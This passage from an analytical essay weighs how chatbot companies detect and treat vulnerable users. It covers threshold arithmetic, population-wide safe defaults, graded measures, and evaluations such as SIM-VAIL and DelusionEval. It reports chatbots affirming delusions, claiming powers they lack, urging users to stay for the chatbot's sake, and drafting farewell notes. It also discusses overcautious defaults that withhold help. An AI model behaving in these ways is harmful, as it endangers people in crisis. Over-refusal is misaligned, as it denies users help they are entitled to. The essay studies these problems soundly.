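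How bad a missed user is compared with a wrong flag is a value judgement, and decisions about small measures, such as showing a helpline, are sensitive to it. If a missed user counted as 100 times worse than a wrong flag, the helpline threshold would be about 1%, and Joan would not see the helpline. The rule also requires a true probability. A company that mistook Joan's score of 0.78 for a 78% chance would call her sister.

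### A gate or strict rules for everybody

A binary gate also affects users it doesn't flag, because it relaxes the rules for them. The alternative is to keep the strict rules for everyone. The two policies differ only in how they treat unflagged users, so a comparison needs to consider only those users.

Let *b* be the benefit of looser rules to each user who is not vulnerable, and *h* the harm they do to each vulnerable user whom the detector misses. As before, π is the base rate. Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flagged users get the strict rules under both policies, so they drop out of the comparison. Among the rest, a share (1 − π)Sp of all users gain *b* each and a share π(1 − Se) lose *h* each. The gate is better when the total gain is larger than the total loss:

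(1 − π)Sp × b > π(1 − Se) × h

This is the same as

h/b < (1 − π)Sp / [π(1 − Se)]

The right-hand side is the number of users who benefit for each user the detector misses. Specificity is 99% throughout the table, and all the figures are illustrative.

| | Expressed crises | Expressed and hidden crises | Undisclosed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.15% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 48% | 50% |
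| Users per million who gain | 988,515 | 987,030 | 940,500 |
| Users per million whom the detector misses | 75 | 1,560 | 25,000 |
| The gate is better if h/b is below | about 13,000 | about 630 | about 38 |

If the company counts only crises that users express, the gate is better unless the harm to a missed user is more than about 13,000 times the benefit to each of the other users. That is a strong case for sorting when the benefit is substantial. If the company also counts hidden crises, the limit falls to about 630, even though the software is the same.

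The last column is closer to people who are prone to delusion or otherwise fragile but not in an obvious emergency. Its base rate of 5% is at the low end of the clinicians' estimate for delusional thinking. A sensitivity of 50% is probably generous, because many of these people never mention their vulnerability to a chatbot, and some, like Allan Brooks, don't know about it themselves. If the sensitivity were 22%, as McHugh and colleagues found for expressed suicidal thoughts outside psychiatric settings, the limit would be about 24.

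The detector adds little here. If it flagged 1% of users at random, the limit would be 19, so a sensitivity of 50% only doubles that limit. For expressed crises, the illustrative detector raises the limit about twentyfold, from 666.

But *h* is an average, and most people with an undisclosed vulnerability would come to no harm. Suppose a disaster does a million times as much harm as the benefit does good. If looser rules cause one disaster per 100 missed users in an acute crisis, *h/b* is 10,000, and the gate is still better than strict rules for everybody. If they cause one per 10,000 missed users in the wider group, *h/b* is 100, which is above 38, and the gate is worse. At one per 50,000, *h/b* is 20, and the gate is better. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic, so a company that claims its gate does more good than harm is relying on a rate it hasn't measured.

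The formula also assumes that the strict rules work. In the Raine and Rottenberg cases, the chatbot detected the danger and, if the accounts are right, still helped with things it should have refused. If strict rules protect people only half the time, failing to flag someone adds less harm, but so many flagged users are still harmed that the company should fix the rules before it improves the detector. If the strict rules lead to cold refusals, some vulnerable users may be better off under the looser rules, which would make *h* negative for them.

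The formula omits several other harms. The detector scans everybody's messages, including those of people it never flags. Wrongly flagged users may feel singled out, which they wouldn't if the same rules applied to everybody. And if flags have unpleasant consequences, more people stop talking about their mental health and the detector's sensitivity falls.

Adding up gains and losses also ignores who gets them. In the first column, 988,515 people get a slightly more useful or enjoyable chatbot, and 75 people bear all the harm. Some would say that no number of small conveniences can make up for a death. Others would answer that societies accept such trade-offs whenever they set a speed limit, and that strict rules also harm people if they drive them away from a source of help.

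The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same groups. If a detector works worse in Polish than in English, Polish-speaking users will make up more than their share of the 75, and English speakers will get most of the benefit.

The company also gains subscriptions and use from looser rules, and it faces consequences for only some of its mistakes. Wrongly flagged users can cancel or complain, as ChatGPT subscribers did over rerouting. Missed users don't know that the software has made a decision about them, so they can't appeal it, and the company may learn of the mistake only if their families find the chats.

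## Making the default safe for every user, and where that falls short

A detector's mistakes matter less if the chatbot has a safe default, meaning that it treats every user in a way that would be acceptable even if that user were vulnerable. If ChatGPT had never told any user that his mathematics would save the world, OpenAI would not have needed a detector to identify Allan Brooks.

The invented company with a million weekly users has 1,500 people who express a crisis and another 1,500 who hide one, and its detector misses 1,560 of these 3,000. If the chatbot handles 75% of the missed users badly, that is 1,170 people a week. A detector that caught every expressed crisis would only reduce this to about 1,114, because nearly all the missed users are hiding their crisis. If a better default cut the share handled badly to 20%, the number would fall to 312, even with the old detector.

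These figures overstate the default's benefit, because many people who hide a crisis only ask for things like recipes, and the replies are unlikely to harm them. If only one in twenty of the hidden cases ever gave the chatbot a chance to do harm, the better default would prevent harm to about 82 people a week, compared with 56 for the perfect detector.

### Many people at small risk

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made the general case for this kind of prevention in 1985. Doctors usually look for people at high risk and treat them, which Rose called the high-risk strategy. His population strategy instead lowers everybody's risk a little. This can prevent more cases, because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Rose's example was Down's syndrome. In the figures he cited, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, less than one birth in a thousand,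 but because they had 78% of all babies, they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the cases.

The population strategy has a drawback that Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may do very little for each person who takes part. Most people who fasten a seat belt today won't crash. Similarly, most users gain little from a chatbot that refuses to flatter them, and some will resent it. Other papers, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, use the same phrase to describe how most cases can come from people at low or moderate risk.

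Rose's argument fits problems that vary by degree. When a health problem is spread continuously through a population, a small change in the average can considerably change how many people have it, according to *Public mental health from an international perspective*. In the earlier illustration of 10,000 users, 500 were above the company's cut-off for severe depression. If everyone's severity fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 405 would be above it. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's default behaviour can lower average severity by even that much.

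Yip, So and colleagues (2014), in *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics*, applied the argument to suicide in Hong Kong. In their model, lowering the yearly suicide rate by 1 per 100,000 prevents 67 deaths among people without a mental illness and 2.3 among people with one. This comparison favours the population strategy because the rate was about 8 per 100,000 in the healthy group and 250 in the ill group, so a reduction of 1 lowers the first rate by about 12% and the second by 0.4%. In the same model, lowering both rates by a tenth would prevent about 56 deaths among the healthy and 59 among the ill.

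Sometimes most cases come from the high-risk group. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* reports a test of a prediction tool on 16,387 patients. With a cut-off of 1%, the tool classed about a quarter of them as high risk, and 77 of the 139 suicides were in that quarter. The other 62 were among patients classed as low risk, so neither a high-risk strategy nor a population-wide one would have been enough alone. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* points out that Rose accepted that the two were compatible.

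Rose also warned that researchers can overlook a cause when everybody is exposed to it. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing one person with another would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every user has a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that studies which users become deluded will mostly learn about differences between the users.

He also trusted some population measures more than others. Removing a harmful exposure, such as cigarette smoke, is probably safe. Giving everybody something new to protect them requires good evidence, because a tiny risk to each person can outweigh a tiny benefit. His example was a cholesterol drug that seemed, in a large trial, to have killed more people than it saved. By this standard, a company needs little proof before it stops its chatbot from endorsing delusions, but it should test a crisis banner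 before showing it in every chat.

### How safe the newer defaults are

Transluce's evaluation of August 2026 is the largest independent test of how chatbots treat people in crisis. It covered roughly 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants from eight developers. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make these users more realistic. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

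Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users find human support. Transluce tested the models through the developers' API, which lets software use a model directly, so the improvement is in the models' own behaviour and doesn't depend on banners in a company's app.

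Even a 2% rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, which would be 700,000 out of a billion. If each had one conversation, with the same results as Transluce's simulated users, a chatbot with a 2% rate would reinforce the delusions or mania of 14,000 people a week, and one with a 36% rate would reinforce those of 252,000. This is only an illustration, and the real rates are probably lower because Transluce chose hard cases.

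Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Axios reports that models increasingly give help and harm in the same reply, for example by urging users to seek support and then supplying what they asked for. This is better than supplying it without comment, but a farewell note is still unsafe when it comes with a hotline number.

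A test on real conversations gave more mixed results. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed excerpts to newer models and had a language model judge the replies. The original chatbots scored 86% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, because the researchers had picked harmful excerpts. GPT-5.4 scored 16%, but one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o scored about 50%, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32%.

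A model can also avoid one harm and do little to help with another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored only about 13% for delusional behaviour, but it also scored just 5% for discouraging self-harm and violence, where GPT-5.4 scored 63%. A default that only restricts what the chatbot does can leave a suicidal user without help.

Defaults may also weaken during a long chat. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. This doesn't seem inevitable, because 404 Media describes another study in which the safer models became more cautious as delusional conversations went on.

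Results might differ in the apps most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between the API and the chat interface, although ChatGPT-5 still reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o there. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps.

The Transluce and DelusionEval tests included only people in trouble, real or simulated, so they can't show whether the safer models have become more annoying or less useful for everyone else.

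### The case for knowing the user

The best evidence for taking the user into account comes from tests that vary the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, SIM-VAIL. A language model plays a vulnerable user talking to a chatbot, and another language model scores the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

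The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also wanted the chatbot to do one of six things: confirm a belief, approve or help plan a risky action, give reassurance that let them avoid something, provide a relationship they could depend on, play down their symptoms, or admire their suffering or mania. Each of the 30 resulting kinds of user had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations in all. The model playing the user had instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply.

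The chatbots behaved worst towards users with psychosis or mania and best towards those with OCD. Intent also mattered, with the most concerning replies going to users who wanted admiration, dependence or help with a risky action, and the least concerning to those who wanted reassurance. Some combinations of condition and intent led to worse replies than either would suggest alone. For example, users with OCD usually got fairly safe replies, but less safe ones when they sought dependence or planned something risky.

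For comparison, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents. The chatbots scored significantly lower with these users, so a company that tested only on healthy users would miss much of the danger.

Risk also rose from one exchange to the next, fastest for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some became concerning early and stayed that way, and some recovered. To test whether an early correction would help, the researchers took about 500 conversations, replaced the first reply in each that scored 7 or more with a calmer version, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer than in an unaltered copy, and the difference lasted for all five exchanges they followed. The difference averaged only about 0.4 points out of 10, so a single better reply was not enough to fix a bad conversation.

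Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest using classifiers to look for such turning points, so that risky replies can be rewritten before users see them. Like the classifiers that Adler tried on Brooks's transcript, these would assess the chatbot's replies and not the user's health.

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of the exchanges to check the automated scores. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. This supports the judge only as far as the doctors' ratings can be trusted, and the doctors disagreed a good deal. None of the doctors who gave a speciality was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who helped design the test scored whole conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely.

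All nine models are more than a year old, and newer versions mostly did better than older ones. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also warns that a test designed to provoke bad replies can't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

SIM-VAIL is good evidence for testing chatbots on many kinds of vulnerable people, but weaker evidence for labelling real users. The chatbots had to respond to what the simulated users wrote, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so safely almost every time, with an average score of 1.02 (lower is safer) across all 30 kinds of user. Its score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as simulated user and judge, still below the next best chatbot's 3.02. A single default was therefore acceptable for nearly all of these simulated users, though SIM-VAIL didn't measure how useful or enjoyable it was for healthy ones.

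In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that a default can't suit everybody. They collected ordinary health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions that contained nothing about the person asking. Professionals then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Vulnerability was defined much more broadly than mental illness and included factors such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical skills. Highly vulnerable clients had several of these problems at once.

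A language model scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The replies averaged about 5, or "safe", for the generic user. The table gives the approximate scores for the same replies when the model had information about the client's circumstances.

| Client's vulnerability | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
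| Medium | 4 | 5 |
| High | 3 | 3 |

Real users might mention their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Choosing the facts that professionals thought most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would be likely to mention, and the two lists were almost the same.

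Nobody checked the judge's scores against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Disclosure may have helped so little because five facts were too few, or because the chatbots used them poorly. Each chatbot also had to answer immediately, whereas a good financial adviser would have asked questions first.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) similarly reports that eight models that read both images and text gave safer replies when they had the user's background. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because one of the five measures was how well a reply fitted the user's situation. But the models needed to be given the background, because none of them could reliably work out a hidden vulnerability from the images and conversation alone.

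A user who discloses a mental-health condition may get worse service. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents harmless multi-step tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 62% with no information about the user, 56% with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and 52% when that description also included "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60%, 51% and 45% in the same three conditions. The effect of the added sentence was modest and not always statistically reliable, and some models' scores hardly changed. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) explains that personal context can also make a chatbot too permissive, because the model may mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

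SIM-VAIL and *Safe for Whom?* are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of harm. Many of the bad replies in SIM-VAIL, such as agreeing that strangers are sending someone signals, would be bad for almost anybody, so a default can rule them out. The advice in *Safe for Whom?* was sound for some clients and risky for others, so making it safer for one group could make it worse for another.

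### Which behaviours suit everybody

The earlier comparison between a binary gate and strict rules depended partly on how much ordinary users gain from looser rules. That gain differs by behaviour, so a company can decide on each one separately. The losses in the last column of this table are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| What the chatbot would stop doing | Who might be safer | What other users would lose |
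|---|---|---|
| Claiming powers it doesn't have | People who rely on it in a crisis | Nothing |
| Affirming delusions | People prone to psychosis or mania | Very little |
| Writing fiction about suicide | People describing their own plans | A serious subject for novelists |
| Giving diet plans | People with eating disorders | Help with losing weight |
| Being warm | People who become dependent on it | Comfort and pleasant conversation |
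| Playing characters | People whose mood depends on a companion | Games, stories and rehearsal for real conversations |
| Arguing bluntly | People who already feel worthless | Honest criticism and practice in debate |

The first row is the easiest, because no user benefits from a false promise like the one ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks about reporting his case.

Not affirming delusions also has few downsides for users who are well. They have bad business plans too, and they benefit when the chatbot points out the flaws. But delusions can be hard to recognise. A woman who writes that her ex-husband is tracking her phone may be ill, or she may be right. If the chatbot treated every such fear as a symptom, it would fail her when she most needed help. It can instead explain how to check the phone without assuring her that he is tracking it, which is useful in either case.

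No default works for every user who asks for fiction about suicide. If the chatbot refuses to write any, it fails novelists, and if it writes whatever anyone asks for, it will sometimes help someone rehearse a suicide. Asking about the user first, as Joan's chatbot does before it helps with her note, is a reasonable compromise when the story contains personal details. But asking everyone who wants a note for a cat-sitter would be silly, so even this default depends on the rest of the conversation.

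For some behaviours, a company can forbid the extreme version for everyone but must still decide how to handle the moderate one. A diet with dangerously little food is bad for almost anyone. But a moderate plan that a doctor would recommend to one user may encourage another user's anorexia. The second user may ask for it in the same words, and may lie if the chatbot asks about eating disorders. OpenAI draws a similar line for violence by limiting detail about past mass attacks.

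A chatbot can easily stop claiming to be the only one who understands a user. Separating helpful warmth from harmful warmth is harder, because ordinary kindness can also encourage dependence. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that adding empathy to reduce another kind of harm might increase dependence. A cold chatbot would be safer for someone who is becoming attached to it but worse for someone who has just been bereaved, and the same person could be in both situations.

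Reassurance poses a similar problem. Most people who ask whether a mole looks worrying or whether they locked the door need one sensible answer. For someone with OCD, each answer can bring brief relief and then another question. The first request may look the same in both cases, but the difference shows by the fifteenth, so the chatbot can respond to the repetition without diagnosing the user.

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that role-play affects people differently. The researchers built a platform modelled on Character.AI and grouped 102 adults by depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The participants talked to the platform's characters for a week, then stopped for a week. The healthy group stayed fairly stable. The three more vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the characters, but their moods fluctuated more, and some participants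 became more depressed after they stopped.

Everyone in the study used the characters, so the vulnerable participants might have had an unsettled fortnight even without them. The researchers had also excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, who might have reacted more strongly. If the difference is real, banning role-play would deprive the healthy group of a harmless pleasure, while allowing it would expose the vulnerable group to some risk. Deng and colleagues want companies to consider vulnerability as well as age when a user signs up, but companies would then be back to having to work out who is vulnerable.

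### What strict defaults take away

Altman complained about how restrictions affect people without mental-health problems, but strict defaults also affect people who have them. A man with depression may want a horror story, a frank opinion of his novel or help with a diet. If the chatbot refuses because its answer might harm some other user, he loses as much as a healthy person would, and perhaps more if he has fewer people to ask.

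Excessive caution can withhold help as well as entertainment. *Suicide risk assessment* describes how doctors may postpone trauma treatment for patients they class as high risk, although about 95% of these patients will never die by suicide. A chatbot that treated every user as high risk might likewise change the subject whenever someone tried to write about being abused. That user would miss out on help much as those patients do, even though nobody had individually labelled them high risk.

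Advice to see a professional, the most familiar cautious reply, helps some users more than others. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, the median country has 13 mental-health workers for every 100,000 people. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) discusses an older criticism of Rose's population strategy: people who are already well off may find it easier to benefit from a measure meant for everyone. A user with good insurance can call a therapist. A user who can't afford one gets almost nothing from the same advice if the chatbot then declines to discuss the problem.

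Strict defaults may also drive people away. Because of the prevention paradox, most users will notice the restrictions more than the protection, and they can easily switch to another company's chatbot. Those most likely to leave may include the users who most want a chatbot that agrees with them, some of whom the default is meant to protect. There are no good figures on how many would leave. A company that saw fewer delusional conversations after tightening its rules would need to find out whether those users had recovered or moved to a more agreeable chatbot.

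## Graded, reversible and user-chosen measures

Where no default suits everybody, a company that wants to treat people differently can use a graded response instead of a binary gate. A graded response is a set of measures of increasing strength, each with its own threshold. A slightly worrying message changes the chatbot's behaviour slightly, and only strong evidence triggers a drastic measure.

### One estimate, several thresholds

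The harm of missing a user in crisis, relative to the harm of a wrong flag, differs between measures. All the measures can therefore use the same estimate of the chance that a user is in crisis, but with different thresholds. The thresholds below are probabilities of crisis, not raw classifier scores, and the harm ratios are illustrative.

| Measure | Harm of wrongly leaving it out, compared with wrongly using it | Threshold |
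|---|---|---|
| A calmer, more careful tone | 2,000 times | 0.05% |
| A link to a helpline | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| A direct question about suicide | 300 times | 0.3% |
| Limits on some content, such as farewell letters | 50 times | 2% |
| Review by a trained person | 10 times | 9% |
| Notice to a third party | 5 times | 17% |

If hidden crises are as common as expressed ones, even unflagged users are above the first two thresholds. The safe default would then include the careful tone and an unobtrusive helpline link.

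Small errors in the estimate matter less than with a binary gate. Users at 1.9% and 2.1% both get the link and the question, and the only difference is whether the chatbot will write a farewell letter for them. However, treatment still depends on several thresholds, and it changes abruptly at the last one. A relative may be woken at midnight for a user at 18% but not for one at 16%.

A single estimate also has to refer to a specific kind of risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes risk as running from self-harm without suicidal intent, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning and an attempt. A 5% chance that somebody is about to attempt suicide is more urgent than a 60% chance that somebody sometimes wishes not to wake up. A company that combines likelihood and severity in one number can't tell these two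 users apart, so it may need a separate estimate for each level of severity.

The measures also differ in how easily the company can undo them. It can reverse a change in the chatbot's tone in the next reply, but it can't take back a message to Joan's sister. Even referring a user to a helpline can have irreversible effects. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some helplines call the police when they judge the danger to be imminent, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital. But a user can ignore a link to a helpline, so the link does less harm than a call the company makes itself.

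### Up the scale and down again

When Joan asked for a note about the house papers, the company put her chance of being in crisis at 0.5%, enough for the chatbot to show her the link and ask whether she was thinking about suicide. Suppose that this time she says yes and adds that she has chosen a day. The company now puts the chance at 90%, which is above every threshold. The chatbot stops drafting the note but keeps talking to her, and asks whether anyone is with her. A reviewer reads the conversation and approves a notice to Joan's sister, whom Joan nominated as her Trusted Contact in the spring. At one in the morning, Joan writes that her sister is on her way.

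This is good news, but the chatbot can't check it, so the company lowers its estimate gradually. The earlier model of how a label goes out of date provides a schedule. If the estimate starts at P₀ and the company learns nothing more, it reaches a threshold τ after

t = ln[(P₀ − π)/(τ − π)] / (λ + μ)

days, where π is again the base rate, and λ and μ are the daily rates of entering and leaving a crisis. With the same illustrative figures as before, Joan's evening would stop justifying a notice after about 8 days, a review after 12, content limits after 19 and a direct question after 31. The thresholds for the careful tone and the link are below the base rate, so those measures never lapse.

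When Joan asks for a soup recipe the next morning, the estimate is still about 74%. The recipe is harmless, so the chatbot can provide it and perhaps ask once how the night went. An active flag should affect how the chatbot handles a risky request, but it needn't come up in every reply.

Some people are surely more prone to crises than others over the long term, so under this schedule Joan's estimate never returns to the average. If 5% of users account for half of all crises, as assumed earlier, it settles at about 0.7%, and the chatbot would have grounds to ask her about suicide for the rest of her life. A company therefore needs a fixed expiry date as well as a falling estimate. It should probably also make the threshold for ending a measure a little lower than the one for starting it. Otherwise, the chatbot will alternate between refusing and granting the same request from a user whose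 estimate hovers around 2%.

### Asking as a second test

A direct question is both a measure and a source of evidence. Suppose the illustrative detector flags 800 users, 12.5% of whom are in crisis, and the question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes | 80 | 70 | 150 | 53% |
| Answers no | 20 | 630 | 650 | 3% |
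| Total | 100 | 700 | 800 | 12.5% |

Answering yes puts users above the threshold for contacting a third party, and answering no puts them below the one for human review. If reviewers read only the chats in which the user said yes, a company with a billion weekly users would need about 4,500 reviewers instead of almost 24,000, and fewer strangers would read private conversations. But nobody would review the chats of 20 of the 100 people in crisis.

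Because of those 20, a denial must not clear the user. A user who denies being in crisis still has a 3% chance of being in one, about 20 times the average, and that figure optimistically assumes that the question detects 80% of people in crisis. If half of them deny it, as Obegi's review of interviews suggests, a denial lowers the chance only to about 7%.

Asking again adds very little information, because somebody who has decided to hide a plan will keep denying it. If each answer were independent of the last, three denials would lower a flagged user's chance to about 0.16%, almost exactly the average. A sensible rule would let a denial switch off the stronger measures and leave the milder ones in place. If Joan says no and explains about her operation, her chance falls from 0.5% to between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on how often people in crisis deny it. The chatbot can then help with the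 note and leave the link on the screen.

A randomised trial published by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in 2005 found no clear evidence that asking students about suicide puts the idea in their heads, as many people worry it could. The 2,342 students, at six high schools in New York State, answered the same survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of those who had been asked and 3.9% of the others reported having had suicidal thoughts since the survey, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked seemed slightly less suicidal than those who hadn't.

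In a later review, published in 2014, Dazzi and colleagues also found that none of 13 studies showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found a small decrease. However, people in these studies mostly knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers had usually arranged help for anyone who needed it. Neither is usually true when a chatbot asks about suicide in the middle of a request about cat food. The evidence makes it unlikely that the question itself is dangerous, but it doesn't show how users would react to being asked every week.

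Saltz and Leibowicz's guide describes Question, Persuade, Refer, a method in which members of the public learn to ask someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. The guide also reports one expert's suggestion that chatbots could take on this role instead of trying to be an emergency service.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot test from the mental-health company Spring Health. It scores whether a chatbot detects risk, then asks clear and direct follow-up questions, and then takes suitable action. In an early trial, an automated judge gave Claude Opus top marks for detecting risk in 86% of conversations, but rated its follow-up questions as neutral or a missed opportunity in 34%. The judge and human clinicians agreed on only 41% of ratings for follow-up questions, so the 34% figure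 is uncertain. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a later version that scores whether the chatbot clarifies risk "when needed", which allows for cases where asking would be pointless.

### Watching the chatbot instead

A company can also apply graded measures to its own chatbot. The Microsoft detector from Akpinar and colleagues checks for eight chatbot behaviours. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human life story, a body or emotions. In the other four, it urges the user to stay because it needs them, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade somebody's privacy.

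To train the detector, the researchers used a language model to write prompts that might provoke these behaviours, and collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots. Language models then labelled each reply for all eight behaviours, and the researchers used the majority label from three attempts. One person labelled a sample of 644 replies and agreed with 92.4% of the models' labels.

The finished system is a cascade that flags a reply only if a simple classifier and a language model both flag it. The three options performed as follows on replies the human had labelled, averaged over the eight behaviours.

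| Detector | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 74% |
| Language model alone | 80% | 78% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% |

The cascade also needed 73% fewer calls to the language model than judging everything would have. Its positive predictive value would be lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers had deliberately made the behaviours more common in their data.

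They then ran the detectors on the delusional chats in DelusionEval and on WildChat, a large collection of general chats with older ChatGPT models.

| Share of replies flagged for at least one behaviour | DelusionEval | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Language model alone | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 14.9% | 1.5% |

The cascade flagged about ten times as many replies in the delusional chats as in the general ones, as a useful detector should. But in the WildChat figures, it flagged more replies than the language model alone, which shouldn't happen because the cascade can flag a reply only if the language model also does. One of the two figures may be wrong, so the true contrast could be larger or smaller than tenfold.

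Fiction also made replies hard to classify. In real chats with Replika, a companion app, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body. More than three quarters of these contained stage directions, such as a character sitting down beside the user. These could be false claims or harmless play, depending on whether the user takes them literally, which the text alone doesn't show.

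In DelusionEval the flags came in clusters. After a reply in which the chatbot urged the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, it was 3.6 times as likely. Akpinar and colleagues say this supports tracking flags over a whole conversation. The clustering doesn't show that one such reply leads to another, since the same pattern would appear if a few chatbots behaved this way throughout and the rest hardly ever did. The cause may not matter for monitoring, because a run of flags is a reason to step in either way.

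A graded response to these flags might first rewrite a single reply, then remove the chatbot's memory of an invented romance, then end the role-play. A user flagged by mistake would lose one warm sentence at the first step, and nobody would have labelled them as ill. The researchers warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations. In SIM-VAIL, correcting one bad reply made the following ones only slightly safer, so the later steps would probably be necessary.

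None of the eight behaviours concerns suicide, and someone in crisis may need help even when the chatbot has behaved perfectly. The company would learn nothing about Joan by monitoring the chatbot's replies.

### Choices made while well

Users can also decide in advance what should happen if they become ill. Psychiatry has a well-developed version of this idea called the psychiatric advance directive. In this document, a person who is well records what treatment they want if a later crisis leaves them unable to decide, and they can also name someone to make decisions for them.

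Trusted Contact lets an adult nominate somebody for ChatGPT to alert, and a company could extend the principle to other measures that users choose for themselves. A man with bipolar disorder may know that he sleeps little and spends recklessly when he is manic. He could ask the chatbot to stop helping with investments if he writes through the night three times in a week, and to remind him why he asked. The company wouldn't have to infer his diagnosis or decide what is good for him, because he would have chosen both the trigger and the measure.

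When he becomes manic, he may feel better than ever and want to cancel the setting. Lawyers call a commitment meant to survive this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. American states differ on whether patients can revoke an advance directive after losing the capacity to decide. For a chatbot, a reasonable compromise would be to let users tighten a setting immediately but make them wait two days to loosen it. This would delay him only briefly if he has simply changed his mind about investing. If he is manic, he may still use the two days to open an account with another company, which no setting can prevent.

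Flags are also more reliable when users choose the measures in advance, because people who sign up after an earlier crisis probably have a higher base rate of crises than other users. The company can ask for their explicit consent to process health data when they sign up.

The main objection is that few of the people who need such tools set them up. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities and reported in 2006 that 4% to 13% had completed an advance directive, although 66% to 77% wanted one if somebody would help them. In a randomised trial the same year, Swanson's group offered patients a session with a trained helper, and 61% of them completed a directive or named a decision-maker, compared with 3% of the control group.

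A settings page that nobody mentions will probably reach very few people, but an offer of help might reach many more. A chatbot is well placed to make that offer, for instance when a user mentions having recovered from depression. Such an offer would still miss anyone like Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and no reason to plan for a crisis.

The evidence that directives improve later outcomes is mixed. In a French trial with 394 patients, published by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues in 2022, people with experience of mental illness helped patients write their directives. Over the next year, 27% of these patients were admitted to hospital against their will, compared with 40% of the control group. A larger English trial of a similar document, the joint crisis plan, found almost no difference, with 18% admitted against their will compared with 20% of the control group. The researchers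 found that many clinicians had not taken the planning meetings seriously. A chatbot setting avoids that problem because the software should carry out the user's instruction whatever anyone thinks of it, but it can do so only if it detects when the instruction applies.

### Scoring replies at every level

A graded response needs a test that includes mild cases as well as emergencies, such as MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI published in September 2026.

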